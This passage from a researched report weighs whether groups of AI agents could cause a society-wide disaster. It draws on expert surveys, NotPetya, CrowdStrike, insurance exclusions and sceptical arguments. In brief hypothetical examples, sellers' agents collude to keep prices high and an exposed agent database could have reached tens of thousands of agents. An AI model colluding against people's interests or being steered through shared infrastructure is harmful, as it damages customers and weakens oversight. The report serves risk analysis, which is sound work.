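People who answered the survey may worry about AI more than those who didn't, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. The survey's figures match those on forecasting websites only to within a factor of ten, so a risk put at 10% might be 1%.

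News reports can make the results seem more alarming than they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the highest figures as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. But an expert who expected $100 billion in losses and no deaths would also have given points to catastrophe. Adding up the 24 percentages would also be wrong, because one disaster could count under several risks.

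The survey's definition of catastrophe also differs from this report's, which depends on whether anyone can undo or absorb the harm. On the survey's scale, a leak of ten million people's psychiatric records would be "severe", one level below the top, although the harm is permanent. A loss of $100 billion might count as catastrophic on that scale even if governments could cover it.

Timing may matter most for personal agents. The last round ended in November 2025, just as the first version of OpenClaw came out, so the experts judged groups of agents before many people had given an agent access to their mail and files. They might rate the risk higher now because so many people have done so, or lower because no disaster followed.

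MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, notes that most established safety rules would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Even if the experts overestimated the chance tenfold, 1% would be high for harm on that scale. The survey is therefore a good reason to take precautions, though it doesn't offer much help in deciding how much to spend on precautions against agents in particular.

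### Warnings without numbers

Other experts have warned about groups of agents without estimating a probability. In May 2026, scientists and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They made the stability of groups of agents one of ten principles for managing them, and judged that methods for such groups were less developed than those for single agents. They also made preparing society for failures a separate priority, because attempts to prevent harm had shown gaps.

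*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, as when two shopping agents each leave the milk to the other. Agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents may also cooperate in ways that people don't want, as when two sellers' agents collude to keep prices high. The report also names seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including network effects and agents' lack of information about one another.

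The most vivid warning is fictional. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 column that appears on Bruce Schneier's website but refers to him as somebody else, imagines a disaster in July 2028:

1. A minor bug disrupts a large internet provider.
2. Its customers' agents automatically rent servers from other cloud companies.
3. Those companies' agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out.
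4. Firms switch to their own servers, and demand for electricity jumps.
5. Agents at the power companies respond with rolling blackouts.
6. Driverless cars lose their connection and pull over, and ambulances get stuck behind them.

Meanwhile, small investors' agents try to profit from the confusion, and the authorities have to close every market. Hundreds of people die, although each agent has done what its owner wanted.

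This story is unlikely because each step depends on the one before. If the bug occurred and each of the next five steps had a one in two chance of following, the whole chain would happen about 3% of the time. But many other chains could end as badly, and nobody can list them all. The story is useful for finding weak points. For instance, it gives a reason to check with a power company whether its software could cut off customers without a person's approval.

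The column also argues that most published advice on agents comes from consultancies and cloud companies, which sell protection to individual firms. Nobody can sell protection against a failure of the whole system in the same way, so governments have to deal with it, and the column reported little sign that they were. Several central banks have since taken up the subject, so that criticism is less fair now. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has also urged policymakers to respond soon, while agents are still new.

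### Two software disasters

In June 2017, attackers hid malicious software in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The software, which researchers named NotPetya, spread by itself through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying didn't bring the files back. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

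In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, then crash again each time they restarted. No attacker was involved. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Organisations in more than 60 countries | About 8.5 million computers, under 1% of those running Windows |
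| Duration | Much of the damage within hours | 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the update |
| Estimated loss | More than $10 billion worldwide | $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, without Microsoft |
| Recovery | Weeks or months for the worst-hit firms | About 99% of the affected computers within ten days |

The White House estimated the losses from NotPetya, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated those from CrowdStrike. The estimates cover different groups of victims, so they show only that both losses were in the billions.

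By the definitions used here, both failures were arguably systemic, at least for shipping in 2017 and air travel in 2024, but neither was catastrophic for society. The Danish shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It was lucky that an office in Ghana had lost power during the attack, which saved the only surviving copy of some essential network data. Its chairman later said that staff working by hand had kept about 80% of the usual volume moving. A company whose AI agents had done that work for ten years might manage much less.

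The NotPetya and CrowdStrike disasters were so large because one supplier's update reached a great many computers before anyone noticed a problem, and an update to an agent can do the same. NotPetya also used passwords it found on one computer to get into others, and agents hold many passwords. CrowdStrike's program had deeper access to the computer than most agents have, but most agents can do more with a person's mail and money.

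CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little more than an hour, but people still had to repair many of the computers by hand. Repairing all 8.5 million at 15 minutes each would take about two million hours. A faulty AI model could be quicker to fix, because the provider can replace it on its own servers without anyone touching customers' computers. Unlike a crashed computer, however, an agent with a faulty model may keep paying the wrong people until somebody notices.

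NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is a tenth of the survey's $100 billion threshold. To reach that threshold through theft, attackers would have to take $10,000 from each of ten million agent owners. If every bank enforced a cap of $200 a day, attackers would have to take that much from 500 million owners to reach it in one day. A failure could also cause losses on that scale indirectly, through a banking crisis or a long interruption to trade.

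Counting the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017, ordinary software has caused at least three failures within ten years, each with estimated losses in the billions. It would be surprising if agents with similar reach never caused one, but we can't predict from this record how soon they would.

### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI or a coordinated attack, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, the Associated Press reported that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

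Chance alone produces such clusters fairly often. If large outages happened at random, once a week on average, five or more would fall in the same calendar week about once every five years. If any seven days in a row count, such a cluster would occur every year or two.

The outages may have a weaker connection to AI, because organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage, while Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own. If rushed repairs contributed to several of the outages, AI would have made those outages more likely without any agent failing. The week's outages therefore shouldn't count as a failure of agents.

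### Why insurers fear a thousand small claims

An insurer can prepare for one very large claim because each policy limits the payout. If the limit is $50 million, the insurer knows the most it can lose on that customer and can pay another company, a reinsurer, to bear part of the loss. But policy limits don't control how many customers claim at once. If an insurer has 10,000 customers with limits of $1 million each, one shared fault that affects 1,000 of them could cost it $1 billion, even though no single claim is unusual.

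Insurers limit how many hurricane claims they face at once by not insuring too many houses on one stretch of coast. Spreading policies across regions gives less protection against a software fault, because a bakery in Ohio and a law firm in Madrid may depend on the same AI model without knowing it. Reinsurance also helps less, because other insurers may be claiming from the same reinsurer for the same fault.

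Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used agents, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses at once. The same article reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

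In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An insurer that adds one to a shop's general policy could refuse a claim the policy might otherwise have covered. The owner might not learn of the exclusion until her AI agent had caused the damage.

Some insurers, by contrast, sell cover specifically for AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a similar product, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays for losses from faulty AI tools. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sets a safety standard for agents and links insurance to audits against it. Selling this cover is consistent with excluding AI losses from ordinary policies. An insurer that tests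 one firm's chatbot and limits the payout knows roughly how much it could lose, but it doesn't if AI claims can arise under any ordinary policy.

NotPetya gave insurers a reason to want clear policy wording. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies for losses from NotPetya, and its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

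An exclusion is therefore weak evidence that a disaster is likely. Insurers also exclude wars in countries that have been at peace for decades, because a war would bring too many claims at once. The AI exclusions show that some insurers think AI could cause losses for many customers at once and don't know how to price that risk. Since 2023, investors have been able to buy bonds that pay interest but lose money if cyber incidents cost an insurer more than an agreed sum. The price of a similar bond for failures of AI agents would be better evidence than an exclusion, because it would at least show what people with money at stake thought of the risk.

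### The case for expecting no disaster

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known sceptical argument. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. A new model may appear suddenly, but organisations need years to change how they work around it, and longer where mistakes are dangerous, because of regulation and their own caution.

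Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI in many ways without making the model itself perfectly safe, such as limiting its permissions, monitoring it, and building systems that stop safely when something fails. They say careless companies tend to suffer for their accidents, and give the example of self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents while the more cautious Waymo kept growing. They have separately argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, an argument that would also apply to the Delphi survey.

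Much of the evidence on agents fits this account. British financial firms mostly keep their agents away from payments and trades, and large US banks have blocked their customers' agents. As of December 2026, there is no known case of agents stopping an essential service across a whole country or causing losses in the billions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for the millions of private owners of AI agents than for the institutions that people usually worry about most. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but one person can install OpenClaw in an evening and give it a bank password. Market pressure also works best when victims can tell who harmed them and the company can pay, but a fault shared by many agents could cost more than the company is worth.

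### What two quiet years can prove

Agents have been in wide use for about two years without a society-wide disaster. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a disaster was. If the chance of a disaster in any year is *p*, the chance of two years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)².

| Chance of a disaster each year | Chance of two quiet years | Quiet years needed before this chance looks implausible |
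|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 64% | 14 |
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 5% | 90% | 59 |
| 1% | 98% | 299 |

The last column uses a common standard, which treats a yearly chance as implausible if a quiet period that long would occur less than 5% of the time. By that standard, two quiet years rule out only yearly chances above 78%. They make 50% look doubtful but hardly help to distinguish 5% from 1%, which is about the lowest figure that the Delphi experts' answers imply.

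The quiet period should still change some people's minds. Someone might at first consider a yearly chance of 50% and one of 5% equally plausible. After two quiet years, she should see only a 22% chance that the higher figure is right, and her overall estimate for the next year should fall from about 28% to 15%. Someone who was already sure of 5% would have no reason to change her estimate.

Sceptics can strengthen their case by pointing to smaller failures. In many regions, earthquakes ten times as strong are about ten times as rare, so scientists can use frequent small ones to estimate how often large ones will occur. If losses from agents followed the same rule and 100 a year exceeded $1 million, we would expect one a year above $100 million but only one a century above $10 billion. Nobody seems to publish a count of losses from agents by size, though it would be very useful.

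But even a good count could mislead, because shared faults may not follow that rule. One CrowdStrike update file stopped 8.5 million computers after years of updates without an incident of that size. Its customers had not seen a series of increasingly large crashes beforehand. Near misses may be a better guide to the risk from agents. Moltbook's open database caused little known harm, but one person could have used it to reach tens of thousands of agents.

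People may also soon use more agents, and give them more access, than they did over the past two years. If the chance of a disaster grows in proportion to the number of agents that can move money, and that number rises tenfold, the past two years without a disaster would be no stronger evidence of safety than about ten weeks without one at the higher number.
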